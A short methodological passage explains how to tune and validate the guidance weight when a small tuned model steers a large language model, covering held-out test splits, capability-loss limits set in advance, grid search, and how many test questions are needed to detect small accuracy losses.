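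1. Collect behaviour tests and capability tests that resemble the intended use, and split each into a tuning half and a final half. Include tasks with long written answers, and check harmless requests if the guide teaches refusal.
2. Score the large model alone on the tuning half with the prompt that suits it best, including worked examples if they help. Score the tuned guide alone as well, to see whether the large model is worth running.
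3. Before trying any weights, decide how large a capability loss is acceptable on each test. An average could let a gain in one subject hide a collapse in another.
4. Run a coarse grid, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and discard weights that produce repetition or nonsense. If the best remaining weight is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
5. Among the weights that stay within every capability limit, choose the one with the best behaviour score. If two are about equal, take the lower one, since the price of guidance rises with α.
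6. Fix that weight and run the final half once. If the loss exceeds a limit there, use the large model without guidance or find a different guide.

The tests have to be large enough to detect the losses that matter. If guidance changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.10/n) for n questions. The 95% margin is about ±2 points with 1,000 questions and more than ±4 with 200. Checking even roughly whether a loss stays within one point would take about 4,000 questions, more than most of the benchmarks in these studies contain.
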